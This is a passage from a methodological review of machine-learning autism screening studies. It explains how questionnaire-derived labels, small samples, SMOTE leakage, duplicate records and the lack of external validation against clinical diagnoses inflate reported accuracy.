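Nobody who scored 5 or less has a positive label, but 37.4% of those who scored 6 or more have a negative one. Ben Ammar and Karamti conclude that the label follows the score only approximately.

A simpler possibility is that the labels use a cut-off of 7. This would be an easy mistake to make, because NICE's guidance gave that cut-off for a decade. Waldren, Livingston and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Using an Optimal Cut-Off Value*, reviewed how researchers reported the AQ-10 and found that 27% of reports gave a cut-off that was too high or otherwise suboptimal, while another 31% were ambiguous. They also combined 25 published datasets with a total of 13,692 participants. Of the people who scored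 6 or more, 36.8% scored exactly 6 and would no longer count as having high autistic traits if the cut-off were 7.

If 36.8% of the 2,880 high scorers in the Kaggle release also scored exactly 6, a cut-off of 7 would give about 1,060 of them a negative label. The actual number with a negative label is 1,076. The two groups may have different spreads of scores, but a difference of only about 16 records makes a cut-off of 7 the most likely explanation.

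Ben Ammar and Karamti's own benchmark supports the idea that the labels were computed from the questionnaire answers. Three of the models reached an F1 of 1.000 when the questionnaire score was among their inputs. This would be very unlikely if people with the same score had different labels and nothing else in the data explained the difference. Labels set by a cut-off of 7 for older people and 4 for toddlers would make such a result easy to reach.

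Descriptions of the app differ on which cut-off it used. Hossain and colleagues found that a score of 7 or more always went with "YES" in the child, adolescent and adult files, although elsewhere they write that a score of 7 gives "No". Baadel and colleagues put the cut-off at 6. Thabtah, Spencer and colleagues (2022) give two versions in *Autism screening*. In an example in their introduction, a score of 6 means "Yes", but in their description of the data, the score must be above 6. The app may have changed between versions, or used one cut-off for its advice and another for its labels. Without checking the file in question, a reader can't tell which label a person who scored exactly 6 was given.

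But a cut-off of 7 cannot fully explain the results. If each stored score were the sum of the ten stored answers, the answers would determine the label just as the score does. Logistic regression would separate the labels perfectly, and it could allow for the toddlers' lower cut-off because the models' inputs also identified the toddlers. Yet no model in the audit got above about 0.95 without the score.

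Singh and colleagues trained separate models for each age group, which helps locate the problem. The table gives the AUC for four of their models, the first three with default settings. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on many artificial datasets.

| Model | Adults | Children | Adolescents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 1.000 | 0.884 | 0.838 |
| AdaBoost | 1.000 | 0.884 | 0.840 |
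| XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.958 | 0.857 |
| TabPFN | 1.000 | 0.963 | 0.900 |

Unlike the adult labels, the labels for children and adolescents do not follow a simple sum. If they did, logistic regression would score 1.000 in those columns too, whatever the cut-off.

In its usual default form, AdaBoost adds up votes from trees that each use a single answer, so, like logistic regression, it can only give each answer a separate contribution. The two methods perform almost identically. XGBoost and TabPFN, which can let the effect of one answer depend on another, do better. This suggests that the label in the child and adolescent data depends on combinations of answers, which would not happen if it came from a plain sum.

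One possible explanation is that the child data include toddlers' Q-CHAT-10 records, with labels based on a cut-off of 4. That might explain part of the result for children, but not the result for adolescents, who were all at least 12.

Inconsistent coding is another problem. Logistic regression can work if a 1 always means a point scored or always means agreement, but not if the data mixes the two. Merging files from two sources can easily create this mixture.

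Some evidence suggests that the added records are the cause. Rasul, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Early Diagnosis*, reached 100% accuracy with logistic regression on the original UCI file of 292 children. Singh and colleagues' child data has 2,514 records, mostly from the second source. The comparison is useful only if Rasul and colleagues' model was not also given the stored score, which is among the columns they list.

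The mismatch has no confirmed explanation yet. Listing by age and source the records whose answers do not add up to the stored score would narrow down the possible causes.

A model trained with a cut-off of 7 learns to clear people who score 6. These people make up more than a third of those who would qualify for referral under the published form. A doctor using the paper form can see the cut-off and question it, but in a trained model it is hidden in the weights.

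### Predicting the score from fewer questions

Some researchers, such as Sollis and colleagues, use these labels deliberately, to predict the full questionnaire's result from fewer questions. That aim is reasonable, and the circularity is harmless as long as nobody claims that the model detects autism. Baadel and colleagues describe earlier work by Thabtah that reduced the inputs to six for adults, eight for adolescents and eight for children.

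High agreement with the full form is partly to be expected, because the chosen questions count toward its total. A toddler who scores a point on four of the five chosen questions has already reached the cut-off, whatever the other five answers are.

An app can also save time without any machine learning, by stopping as soon as the result is certain. On the Q-CHAT-10, it could stop after four answers that score a point or seven that do not. On the AQ-10, with a cut-off of 6, it could stop after six answers that score a point or five that do not, so an adult with no autistic traits would answer only five questions. The result is always the same as on the full questionnaire. A shortened version based on a classifier ought to be compared with this method, since a classifier can skip more questions only by getting some results wrong.

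### Relabelling the records by clustering

Thabtah, the app's creator, acknowledges in a paper with Spencer and colleagues that a model trained on such labels will be biased towards the questions in the screening method. They tried to fix this with new labels.

The researchers started with 2,048 records from ASDTests and a related app, Autism AI, and removed 93 that looked like repeat entries. They then used a self-organising map, which places people with similar answers close together on a grid, in this case one with 225 positions. Everyone at a given position received the most common screening label there as their new label.

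The new labels depend on the scoring function, although the paper presents them as independent of it. The map groups people by the same ten answers, and each group is named according to the old labels. The new labels are therefore a smoothed copy of the old ones, which they matched in 85.6% of cases.

The researchers next compared each person's original label, new label, and the label predicted by Autism AI's neural network. They dropped the 274 people whose three labels did not all match, leaving 1,681. A random forest reached 96% accuracy on this smaller set, significantly better than on the full one. But they had removed the hardest cases from both the training and test data, so accuracy would have risen even if the labels had not improved. The researchers note that records with matching labels are easier to classify.

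Unlike the public files, these records included whether each user reported a formal autism diagnosis. When the random forest was used to predict that answer, its accuracy on the smaller set fell to 68%, with a positive predictive value of 73% and a sensitivity of 83%. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the people were in the class the researchers counted as positive. A model that always predicted that class would have been right about 67% of the time, so the random forest was barely more accurate. Removing the 274 records made no statistically significant difference either.

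The researchers caution that nobody checked the reported diagnoses and that some users may have taken the test before being assessed. An autistic person who had not yet seen a clinician would be labeled undiagnosed, and flagging them would count as an error. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the answers predict autism, but it illustrates how far accuracy can fall when the label no longer comes from the score.

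Baadel and colleagues also used clustering, before training their classifiers. They present their method as an alternative to the scoring function and report higher accuracy than other techniques. Since the labels in their data came from the score, higher accuracy means closer agreement with the function they wanted to replace.

### An earlier attempt to shorten clinical assessments

A similar dispute arose several years earlier over the ADI-R interview and the ADOS observation. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Shorten the Behavioral Diagnosis of Autism* (2012), Wall and colleagues cut the ADI-R from 93 questions to 7 and reported that their decision tree misclassified one of 1,962 validation cases. Their companion study of the ADOS module for children who speak little or not at all kept 8 of the 29 behaviours that examiners score, with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 94%.

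*Applying machine learning to facilitate autism diagnostics* (Bone and colleagues, 2015) tried to repeat both studies and objected to their labels. The ADOS produces its classification by adding up selected item scores and comparing the total with cut-offs. Wall and colleagues trained models to predict that classification from the item scores, when they could have used the diagnosis that clinicians reach after considering all the evidence. Bone and colleagues note that the official scoring rule reproduces the classification with 100% accuracy, so a model with fewer items can only match it or add errors. The same objection applies equally to the app data.

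The data made the task even easier. The ADOS study's training set had 612 children classified as autistic and only 11 classified as outside the spectrum, and it left out the children in between, who are the hardest to classify. Its validation data had no real children from outside the spectrum, so Wall and colleagues simulated 1,000 by randomly recombining the scores of those in the training data. The ADI-R study's validation data included 17 people without autism, and the model classified nine of them correctly.

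Bone and colleagues then trained the same type of model on a larger download of the original data and on an independent dataset with more non-autistic children. The table shows the average of sensitivity and specificity for separating the clearly autistic children from those outside the spectrum.

| Items used | Original source, larger download | Independent data |
|---|---:|---:|
| The 8 chosen by Wall and colleagues | 87% | 94% |
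| The other 21 | 95% | 95% |
| All 29 | 96% | 99% |

The 21 items that Wall and colleagues had discarded did at least as well as the 8 they kept. This often happens when the items in a test overlap, because many different subsets can then approximate the total. The choice of items was also unstable. On the larger download, the method picked 9 items, only 5 of which were among the original 8. When Bone and colleagues restored the children in the middle category, the result in the independent data fell from 99% to 90% for all 29 items and from 94% to 83% for the chosen 8.

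The shorter ADOS would not have saved much time. A given behaviour may appear during any activity, so an examiner has to run the whole session before scoring any of them. *Neurodevelopmental heterogeneity and computational approaches for understanding autism* adds that the examiners' scores drew on their training and on everything else they had seen of the child. A parent or nurse who scored the same eight behaviours after a brief look might give quite different answers. The ADI-R was a better candidate for shortening, since some of its questions can stand alone.

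Tariq, Daniels and colleagues in Wall's group (2018), in *Mobile detection of autism through machine learning on home video*, asked people without clinical training to rate the behaviours from three-minute home videos of children with and without autism. The raters did not know which children had a diagnosis.

Researchers can also shorten an assessment using clinicians' diagnoses as the labels. *Identifying predictive features of autism spectrum disorders* (2020) did this with the ADOS module for adolescents and verbally fluent adults. The sample was 385 autistic people and 288 people who had been suspected of being autistic but had another psychiatric diagnosis or none. Five items performed nearly as well as the full ADOS. Some circularity is likely, because clinicians usually consider the ADOS when they make a diagnosis. But they also weigh other evidence and can overrule the score, whereas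 the app computes its labels from the questionnaire answers alone.

### What importance plots show

Many papers on these datasets rank the questions by importance and treat the top ones as the main signs of autism. A common ranking method is to shuffle the answers to one question among everyone in the data and measure how much worse the model performs. If the label is computed from the questionnaire score, the ranking mainly describes the scoring rule.

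Under the AQ-10 rule with a cut-off of 6, changing one answer changes the label only if the other nine add up to exactly 5. A question's importance therefore depends on how often the other nine add up to 5 and how much those people's answers to the question vary. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, shuffling the answers makes little difference and the question looks unimportant, even though it is worth one point like all the others.

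In Singh and colleagues' results for adults, the three highest-ranked questions scored 0.722, 0.719 and 0.716 on their scale, and the lowest scored 0.618. Eight different questions ranked first in at least one of the 17 models. Ten questions worth one point each would give much the same flat pattern in any group of people, though Singh and colleagues suggest that it reflects adults learning to mask their social difficulties.

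Rankings of personal details have a different weakness. In Ben Ammar and Karamti's merged data, shuffling age group lowered the AUC by 0.194 and shuffling age lowered it by 0.153, while shuffling family history, jaundice or sex changed it by 0.012 or less. They warn that age mostly indicates which dataset a record came from. They also write that jaundice and family history are linked to the label "by construction". That cannot be right, because neither adds a point to the score, so any link must come from who used the app and how they answered. Hossain and colleagues found almost no link between jaundice and the label. The correlation was below 0.1 for toddlers and adults, and not statistically significant for children and adolescents.

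Researchers need to know who is autistic to find out which questions distinguish autistic people from others. Allison and colleagues had this information when they chose the ten items.

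## Small samples, repeated records and unequal classes

Using clinicians' diagnoses as labels would remove the circularity, but a model's reported accuracy could still be wrong. Developers usually take the training and test records from the same file. If that file covers only a few hundred people, mistakes in dividing and preparing it can raise the reported accuracy by many percentage points.

### Testing on a fifth of the data

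The simplest method is a hold-out split. The developer sets aside some records at random, often 20% of the file, and tests the model on them once. In the UCI adolescent file of 104 records, 20% is 21 people. If the model classifies 20 of them correctly, its accuracy is 95%.

That figure is very uncertain. The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 86% to 104%, but a proportion can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1, gives 77% to 99%, so the model might misclassify anywhere from 1% to 23% of people. Sensitivity is even less certain, because only about 11 of the 21 would be positive and each one the model missed would lower sensitivity by about nine percentage points.

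By the same calculation, Singh and colleagues' perfect scores on 148 adults are fairly precise, with an interval for accuracy of 97% to 100%. Their rankings of models are less certain. On adolescents, the best model had an F1 of 0.837 and the runners-up had 0.808, a difference of about six errors in a test set of about 164 people. A different random split could reverse that order, and they acknowledge this because they used only one.

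A hold-out test also loses its value if the developer keeps changing the model and testing it on the same people. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%. Each version has about a 6% chance of classifying at least 20 of the 21 adolescents correctly. If the versions made errors independently, the chance that at least one would reach that score would be about 70%. Real versions tend to make similar errors, which lowers the chance, but the best result is still likely to be higher than the true accuracy.

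### Cross-validation and nested cross-validation

In k-fold cross-validation, which Sollis and colleagues used with five parts, every record is used for testing once. The result for the adolescents would then depend on all 104 people instead of 21. But in each round, the developer must repeat every step that learns from the data. If they first use all 104 records to pick the most useful questions, then cross-validate a model with those questions, the test records have already influenced the model.

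Nested cross-validation avoids this by using two loops. The outer loop sets aside one part of the data for testing. The inner loop divides the remaining records and uses them to choose the inputs and settings. The developer then trains a model with those choices, tests it on the part set aside, and repeats all these steps with the next part.

The main drawback is computing time. With ten outer parts, ten inner parts and 49 combinations of settings to compare, the developer has to fit about 4,900 models. The ten final models may also use different questions, so their average accuracy describes the method of building a model rather than any single model a clinic could use.

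Some researchers with very few participants test on one person at a time and train on everyone else. Georgescu, Koehler and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning to Study Social Interaction Difficulties in ASD*, advise against this because autistic people differ so much that single-person test sets give unstable results.

### Where the small-sample warning comes from

*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, mostly from brain scans. The median study had 80 participants. Smaller studies reported higher accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, which means sample size accounted for 49% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was nearly as strong among the brain-imaging studies alone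 (−0.64), so differences between types of data do not explain it.

We would expect the opposite, because a model should improve with more examples. To see whether faulty testing could produce the pattern, the researchers generated datasets of 20 to 1,000 imaginary people, each with 50 random numbers and a label unrelated to them. No model can be right more than 50% of the time on new data of this kind. They then tried several testing methods, which differed in which choices were based on all the records, including the test records.

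| Chosen using all the records | Accuracy reported on random data |
|---|---|
| Nothing (hold-out split or nested cross-validation) | About 50% at nearly every sample size |
| Model settings only | Close to 50%, but often slightly too high for the more flexible model |
| Inputs only | Too high at every sample size |
| Inputs and settings | Far too high in small samples, and still too high with 1,000 people |

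Most of the inflated accuracy came from choosing the inputs. Among 50 columns of random numbers, a few will differ between the two groups by chance. If those columns are picked using the test records as well as the training records, the chance differences will also be present in the test records, and the model will appear to have found a real pattern.

Vabalas and colleagues call the method in the last row "K-fold", which can mislead readers. The fault is in using the full dataset to choose inputs and settings before cross-validation starts. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation avoids this if the developer fixes those choices without using the data. In a paper that gives no further detail, "ten-fold cross-validation" could mean either procedure.

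The researchers also tried data in which the groups really did differ, by half a standard deviation in ten of the 50 columns. The best possible rule for such data is right about 79% of the time. When the models were tested soundly, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% at around 700 people. Under the faulty method, models often scored 100% in samples of fewer than 60.

The simulations show that faulty testing can produce the pattern in the 55 studies, but other causes may have contributed. Journals may be more willing to publish a small study if its results are impressive, and large studies often combine several clinics, which makes the task harder.

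Questionnaire models should suffer less from this bias, because it grew with the number of inputs per person. The lowest ratio the researchers tested was one input for every three people. A toddler model with ten answers and four personal details has one input for every 75 people, and even the small adolescent file has one for every seven.

Later that year, Georgescu and colleagues reported that most machine-learning studies of autism still relied on simple cross-validation. They used nested cross-validation to classify 29 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults from videos of conversations, with 4,016 movement measurements per person. The model was 75.9% accurate, correctly classifying 28 of the 29 autistic adults but only 16 of the 29 non-autistic adults. Nested cross-validation removes the bias, but the accuracy estimate is still uncertain because the sample is small. A simple 95% interval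 is about 63% to 85%.

### How many people a model needs

An old rule of thumb for prediction models is to have at least ten positive cases for every parameter, meaning each number the model estimates from the data. A yes-or-no question usually needs one parameter, and a category with three options needs two. Riley, Ensor and colleagues consider this rule too crude. In *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, they recommend doing four calculations and using the largest sample size that results.

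The table applies these calculations to a model for adolescents whose 14 parameters are the ten answers, age, sex, jaundice and family history. It assumes that half of the adolescents are positive. The last two calculations also need a guess at how well the model will fit, given as the Cox-Snell R², which can be at most 0.75 when half are positive. The table uses 0.1, a cautious value from one of the published examples.

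| Aim | People needed |
|---|---:|
| Estimate the overall share of positives to within 5 percentage points | 385 |
| Keep the average error in predicted probabilities to 5 percentage points | 803 |
| Limit overfitting, so that predictions need to shrink towards the average by no more than 10% | 1,189 |
| Keep the model's apparent fit close to its real fit | 348 |

The third calculation gives the largest number. Its formula is

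n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)),

where P is the number of parameters and S is the acceptable shrinkage factor, here 0.9. With P = 14 and R² = 0.1, n is 1,189. The adolescent file has 104 people, less than a tenth of that number. If the model fitted better, with an R² of 0.2, the third calculation would give 558 and the second would set the minimum, at 803.

The adult file of 704 records is closer to adequate. For a model with ten parameters and 30% of people positive, the second calculation gives a required sample of 461 people, and the third gives 849 if R² is 0.1 or 398 if it is 0.2. But the adults lived in 67 countries, and treating each country as a separate category adds 66 parameters. With 80 parameters and an R² of 0.1, the third calculation gives about 6,800 people.

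Some methods reduce overfitting by pulling extreme predictions towards the average. Riley and colleagues caution that these methods do not make up for a small sample, because the developer has to estimate the right amount of correction from the same few records.

They also advise against hold-out splits, which would leave only 83 adolescents for training. They prefer to train on all 104 adolescents and correct the result by bootstrapping. The developer draws a new sample of 104 from the file, allowing repeats, builds a model on it, and measures how much better the model does on that sample than on the original file. The average difference over many such samples estimates how over-optimistic the original result was, and the developer subtracts it from that result. As in nested cross-validation, each round must repeat every choice of inputs and settings.

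Few developers seem to do these calculations. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* cites an earlier review in which 67% of studies were at high risk of bias because their samples were too small.

### Unequal classes

Class imbalance, a large difference between the numbers of positive and negative records, can make a useless model look good. In Singh and colleagues' adult data, about 74% of records are negative, so a program that answers "No" for everyone is right about 74% of the time. It has 100% specificity, but zero sensitivity and an AUC of 0.5.

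The toddler file is unbalanced in the other direction, so the baseline is a program that always answers "Yes". It would be right for 69% of the toddlers and have an F1 score of 0.82. F1 depends on the share of positives, so it is a poor way to compare age groups. Singh and colleagues report a best F1 of 0.915 for children and 0.837 for adolescents, and conclude that adolescents are harder to classify. But always answering "Yes" would score 0.75 for the children and 0.69 for the adolescents, so the mix of labels could account for much of the gap. The best AUC, which does not depend on the mix, was also lower for adolescents (0.900 against 0.963). However, the models were trained on only a third as many adolescents as children. Retraining the child models on an equally small sample would show how much sample size matters.

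Singh and colleagues also devised a penalty score reflecting the harm from each type of error. It assigns 10 points to each missed positive and 2 to each false alarm, divides the total by the number of people, and adds a penalty for inconsistency between rounds of cross-validation. Lower scores are better. They do not compare their models with a program that flags everyone, which would score about 0.80 for the children because 40% of them would be false alarms at 2 points each. The best of the 17 models scored 0.803. For adolescents, flagging everyone would score about 0.94, while the best model scored 2.073.

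This does not make flagging everyone a good policy. When a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, a model should flag anyone whose probability of being positive is above 1/6, or about 17%. A model that uses the common 50% threshold will miss too many people to do well on this measure. Comparing each model with flagging everyone and flagging no one would have revealed the problem.

### How oversampling can leak the test set

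Some developers deal with class imbalance by creating artificial records for the smaller class. The most common method, SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique), picks a real record from that class and one of its nearest neighbours in the class, then creates a new record between them. This is legitimate if developers apply it only to the training data.

Suppose a developer applies it to all 736 adults in the merged data before splitting them:

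1. The file has about 191 positive and 545 negative records.
2. SMOTE creates 354 artificial positives to make the classes equal, which brings the total to 1,090.
3. The developer splits the 1,090 at random into 872 for training and 218 for testing.
4. The test set now has about 109 positives, of which about 71 are artificial.

Each real positive record was used to create 3.7 artificial ones on average, and about three of those will be in the training set. The model has therefore trained on near-copies of the real positive records in the test set. Most of the artificial test records were also made from at least one real record in the training set.

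Basic SMOTE can also leak the class label through fractional answers. It treats questionnaire answers as ordinary numbers, so a record halfway between a 0 and a 1 has an answer of 0.5, which no real person can give. A decision tree can learn that any fraction means "positive" and use this to recognise the artificial records in the test set. Versions of SMOTE designed for categories avoid the fractions but still produce near-copies of real records.

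The correct order is to split the data before applying SMOTE. The training set would have 588 people, 153 of them positive, and SMOTE would create 282 artificial records from those 153 alone. The test set would keep its 148 real people, 26% of them positive. In cross-validation, the developer has to repeat this in every round. Even then, oversampling raises the predicted probabilities, because the model has learned from data in which half of the records are positive.

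Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, measured the effect of applying SMOTE before splitting the data. They used 10,000 random points and labelled 10% of them positive at random, so there was nothing to learn. The AUC was 0.49 without SMOTE, 0.48 when they applied it after the split, and 0.95 when they applied it before.

They also reproduced 11 published studies that predicted premature birth from electrical recordings of the womb. All used the same public dataset of 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early. They could get close to the published results only by oversampling before splitting the data. One study had reported an AUC of 0.99, which fell to 0.54 when they split the data first. Across the 11 studies, the corrected AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. Oversampling after the split did help, but usually by only a few points.

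Readers can catch some errors of this kind from the published numbers alone. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) covers the same episode in its work on checking whether reported scores are possible. With 21 test records, for example, accuracy can be 20/21 (95.2%) or 21/21 (100%), but not 97%. A paper that reports 97% must have used a different test set or averaged several results.

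### Repeated records

Exact copies cause the same problem as near-copies. Suppose a record appears twice and the developer randomly holds back 20% of the file for testing. If one copy is in the test set, the other copy has about an 80% chance of being in the training set.

Singh and colleagues removed 380 duplicate records from the adult data, 6 from the child data and none from the adolescent data. They describe these as records shared between the UCI files and the second source, so the duplicates arose mainly from merging two releases of data from the same app and are not evidence that 380 people took the test twice. The reported duplication rate of 54.0% is 380 divided by the 704 adults in the UCI file. After merging and cleaning, the adult data had only 32 more records than the UCI file alone.

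More than half of the UCI adults appeared in both sources but none of the 104 adolescents did, which is odd. The second source may have contained different adolescents. But if it recorded ages or answers in another format, a search for exact matches would miss any copies and leave them in the data.

Repeats within a single file are harder to interpret. Ten yes-or-no answers allow only 1,024 combinations, so at least 30 of the 1,054 toddlers must have the same answers as another toddler. The real number is certainly much higher because some combinations, such as ten zeros, are far more common than others. Age, sex and family history distinguish many of these children, but two different toddlers can still match on every column.

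Deleting every match would therefore remove some real people, especially those with common patterns of answers. Keeping matching records on the same side of the split is safer, because the model then can't score well on the test by memorising them, whether or not they belong to one person. This may make the test slightly too hard, since real users will often give the same answers as someone in the training data. Reporting the results both ways would show whether the choice matters.

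A prominent genetic study of autism had a much larger overlap. Wang and Avillach reported an accuracy of 88% and an AUC of 0.955 for a model that classified people from common genetic variants, and stated that nobody was in both the training and test sets. Miller, Portlock and colleagues (2025), in *Code Error in “Diagnostic Classification and Prognostic Prediction Using Common Genetic Variants”*, found in the code that, on average, 80% of the test set was also in the training set. When they corrected the error, accuracy fell to 60% and the AUC to 0.61. Even these figures may be too high, because they kept the original study's 100 variants, and the test records may have been used to select them. The journal retracted the paper in May 2025, and JMIR Publications' *Retraction* (2025) cites analytical errors and results that others could not reproduce. Readers could not have found the mistake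 from the paper alone, because the code did not split the data as the paper described.

### What a risk-of-bias review found

*Machine Learning for Autism Spectrum Disorder Prediction* (Alkhaibari and Dong, 2026) reviewed 26 studies that used data augmentation (adding altered or artificial examples) or feature selection (choosing a subset of the inputs). The studies used brain scans, brain-wave recordings, eye tracking or photographs of faces. The review excluded questionnaire studies, so its results do not directly describe models built on the AQ-10 or Q-CHAT-10.

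They assessed the studies with PROBAST, a checklist of 20 questions about whether a prediction study's participants, inputs, outcome or analysis could have distorted its results. They rated 17 studies at high overall risk of bias, 9 at unclear risk and none at low risk. The analysis was at high risk of bias in 42% of studies, mainly because samples were small and researchers had selected inputs by testing them one at a time. The outcome was at high risk in 31%, often because the studies did not show that everyone had been diagnosed by the same criteria.

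Alkhaibari and Dong attribute many of the "unclear" ratings to missing information rather than proven faults. All 26 studies were rated unclear on inputs, largely because PROBAST includes a question about blinding that does not suit this type of study and has no "not applicable" option.

None of the ten augmentation studies in the comparison tested the model with and without each type of added example, so nobody can tell how much the augmentation helped. None tested the model on an outside dataset either. One study reported 100% accuracy from a set of 40 face images. Rotated or mirrored copies of an image can leak between the training and test sets, as SMOTE records can, if a developer makes them before the split.

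The eight feature-selection studies fit the pattern Vabalas and colleagues found. The two smallest, with 59 and 64 participants, reported the highest accuracies, 98% and 94%. The only one that used an outside dataset reported the lowest, 71%.

Applying PROBAST would also reveal the main problem with the app data. One of its questions is whether the inputs were part of the definition of the outcome, and they were for any model that receives the ten answers and predicts a label computed from them.

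### Why rule-derived labels hide a small sample

A model can learn a simple scoring rule from very few records. A training set of 83 adolescents can include at most 83 of the 1,024 possible combinations of answers. But if the label is an unweighted sum with a cut-off, logistic regression can classify most of the other combinations correctly once it finds roughly equal weights.

When the same rule produced every label, the usual checks give false reassurance, and so does nested cross-validation. Developers can also plot a learning curve, which shows how accuracy changes as they add training records. With these labels the curve levels off early, making a small file seem large enough, though a curve for clinical diagnosis might still be rising at that point.

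Sample-size formulas can be misleading in the same way. If the model for adolescents predicted its labels almost perfectly, R² would be close to its maximum of 0.75, and the third calculation would give a required sample of 79 people instead of 1,189. A developer who took the expected R² from published work on the app data might conclude that 104 adolescents were more than enough for that step.

The formula is also less reliable when a model separates the classes very well. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with simulations of models that had ten inputs and 20% positive cases. For an expected AUC of 0.70, the two methods gave similar sample sizes, 1,051 and 1,037 people. For an AUC of 0.90, the formula gave 255, but a stable model needed 482 in the simulations, or 520 if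 the inputs were yes-or-no answers. In about a fifth of the simulated samples of 255, logistic regression produced signs of near-perfect separation, such as probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1. When a rule separates the classes completely, the best-fitting weights grow without limit and the theory behind the formula no longer applies.

Predicting diagnoses is a harder task. For a model that does this from ten answers, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the second of Riley and colleagues' calculations gives a required sample of more than 550 people. The Polish toddler file, whose labels record diagnoses, has 252.

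## Testing against clinical diagnoses in new groups of people

The Polish toddler file is too small to train a reliable model, but researchers can still use it for external validation, which means testing a finished model on people from a different source than its training data. The developer chooses the questions, weights and threshold before the test and does not change them afterward.

When a model is tested on a new group of people, the setting may also be new, such as another country, another language, or a clinic instead of an app. If the model was trained on questionnaire scores, the target may change too, from the score to a clinical diagnosis.

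The meaning of a drop in accuracy depends on what changed in the test. If the people are new but the setting is the same, the drop suggests that the model overfitted its training data. If the setting is new, the model may need retraining or a different threshold. If the model is tested against a new target, such as clinical diagnoses, a drop means that it has been predicting something other than autism, and more records with the old kind of label will not fix that.

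### Four questions, tested on Polish toddlers

Sollis and colleagues trained one XGBoost model on the app's 1,054 toddlers and another on the 506 Saudi toddlers. They repeatedly dropped the least useful inputs until each model used only four questions. In cross-validation, the models predicted whether the full Q-CHAT-10 score was above 3, with an AUC of 0.95 for the app model and 0.98 for the Saudi model.

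The researchers next tested each model on the other dataset, and finally on the Polish toddlers, of whom 135 had an autism diagnosis and 117 were developing typically. For comparison, they cross-validated a four-input model trained on the Polish diagnoses.

| Model and test data | Label | Threshold | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| App model, Saudi toddlers | Score | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
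| App model, Saudi toddlers | Score | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Saudi model, app toddlers | Score | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Saudi model, app toddlers | Score | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| App model, Polish toddlers | Diagnosis | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| App model, Polish toddlers | Diagnosis | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Saudi model, Polish toddlers | Diagnosis | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
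| Saudi model, Polish toddlers | Diagnosis | 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Polish model, cross-validated | Diagnosis | Either | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The AUC stayed at 0.95 or above when the models were moved between the app and Saudi data, even though the people and the language changed. It fell by about 0.1 only in the Polish data, where the target changed as well. This suggests that the change of target was the main cause, but the Polish families also came through diagnostic centres and filled in the longer 25-item form. Testing the same models against the Polish toddlers' own Q-CHAT-10 scores would help to separate these explanations. If the AUC rose back to about 0.95, the change of target would explain the drop.

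Earlier work that Sollis and colleagues cite fits this explanation. Two researchers trained one neural network on the app's toddler data and another on the Polish data. The first had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 93% and 83% for the second, which had to predict diagnoses.

The threshold also transferred badly. At 0.5, the app model flagged about 107 of the 135 autistic toddlers and 23 of the 117 others. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 flagged about 16 more autistic toddlers but also wrongly flagged about 35 more of the others. The researchers had checked the lower threshold on the Saudi data, where specificity was 0.71, so they had no warning that it would fall to 0.50 among these toddlers.

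Using so few questions makes jumps like this more likely. Four yes-or-no answers allow only 16 combinations, so each model can produce at most 16 different probabilities. Lowering the threshold has no effect until it passes one of these probabilities, and then the model flags every child whose answers give that probability. This may also be why the Polish model gave the same results at both thresholds.

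The Saudi model, which was trained on questionnaire scores, had an AUC of 0.87 (95% interval about 0.83 to 0.91, with 252 toddlers), close to the 0.91 of the model trained on diagnoses. The questionnaire carries information about autism, and a model trained to reproduce its score captures some of that information. But the main results do not show how well the plain ten-item score would have done on the same toddlers, so they cannot show that machine learning added anything. Sollis and colleagues recommend using the full Q-CHAT-10 until researchers have validated a shorter version locally against clinical diagnoses.

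The paper is inconsistent about which questions matter most. In its results, the app model kept questions 5, 6, 7 and 9 and the Saudi model kept 2, 5, 6 and 9, so the two share 5 (pretend play), 6 (following someone's gaze) and 9 (simple gestures). The discussion instead lists 2 (eye contact), 5 and 6, and suggests that these three may be robust markers of autism, although only the Saudi model kept question 2. The full model trained on Polish diagnoses gave high importance to questions 3 and 4, both about pointing, which neither four-question model kept.

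### A new setting with the same target

A screening tool can perform worse in a new setting even when it is still predicting the same thing. *Clinical correlates of errors in machine-learning diagnostic model of autism spectrum disorder* (2025) used answers to the Social Responsiveness Scale, a questionnaire about autistic traits, from two groups in Taiwan. The clinical group had 1,203 autistic and 1,182 non-autistic people. The community group had 35 autistic people and 3,297 others.

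Models tested on the same group they were trained on had sensitivities of at least 0.91 and specificities of at least 0.89. When the researchers applied the model trained on the community group to the clinical group, specificity was 0.95 but sensitivity was only 0.65. That model missed about 420 of the 1,203 autistic people, whereas models trained on the clinical group missed between 60 and 110.

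One likely reason is that the community model's training data included only 35 autistic people. Even its original sensitivity was uncertain, since 32 correct out of 35 gives a 95% interval of 78% to 97%. Another likely reason is that only 1% of the community group was autistic, which can make a model predict autism too rarely. In that case, a lower threshold would identify some of the people it missed, and the transferred model's AUC would show how many.

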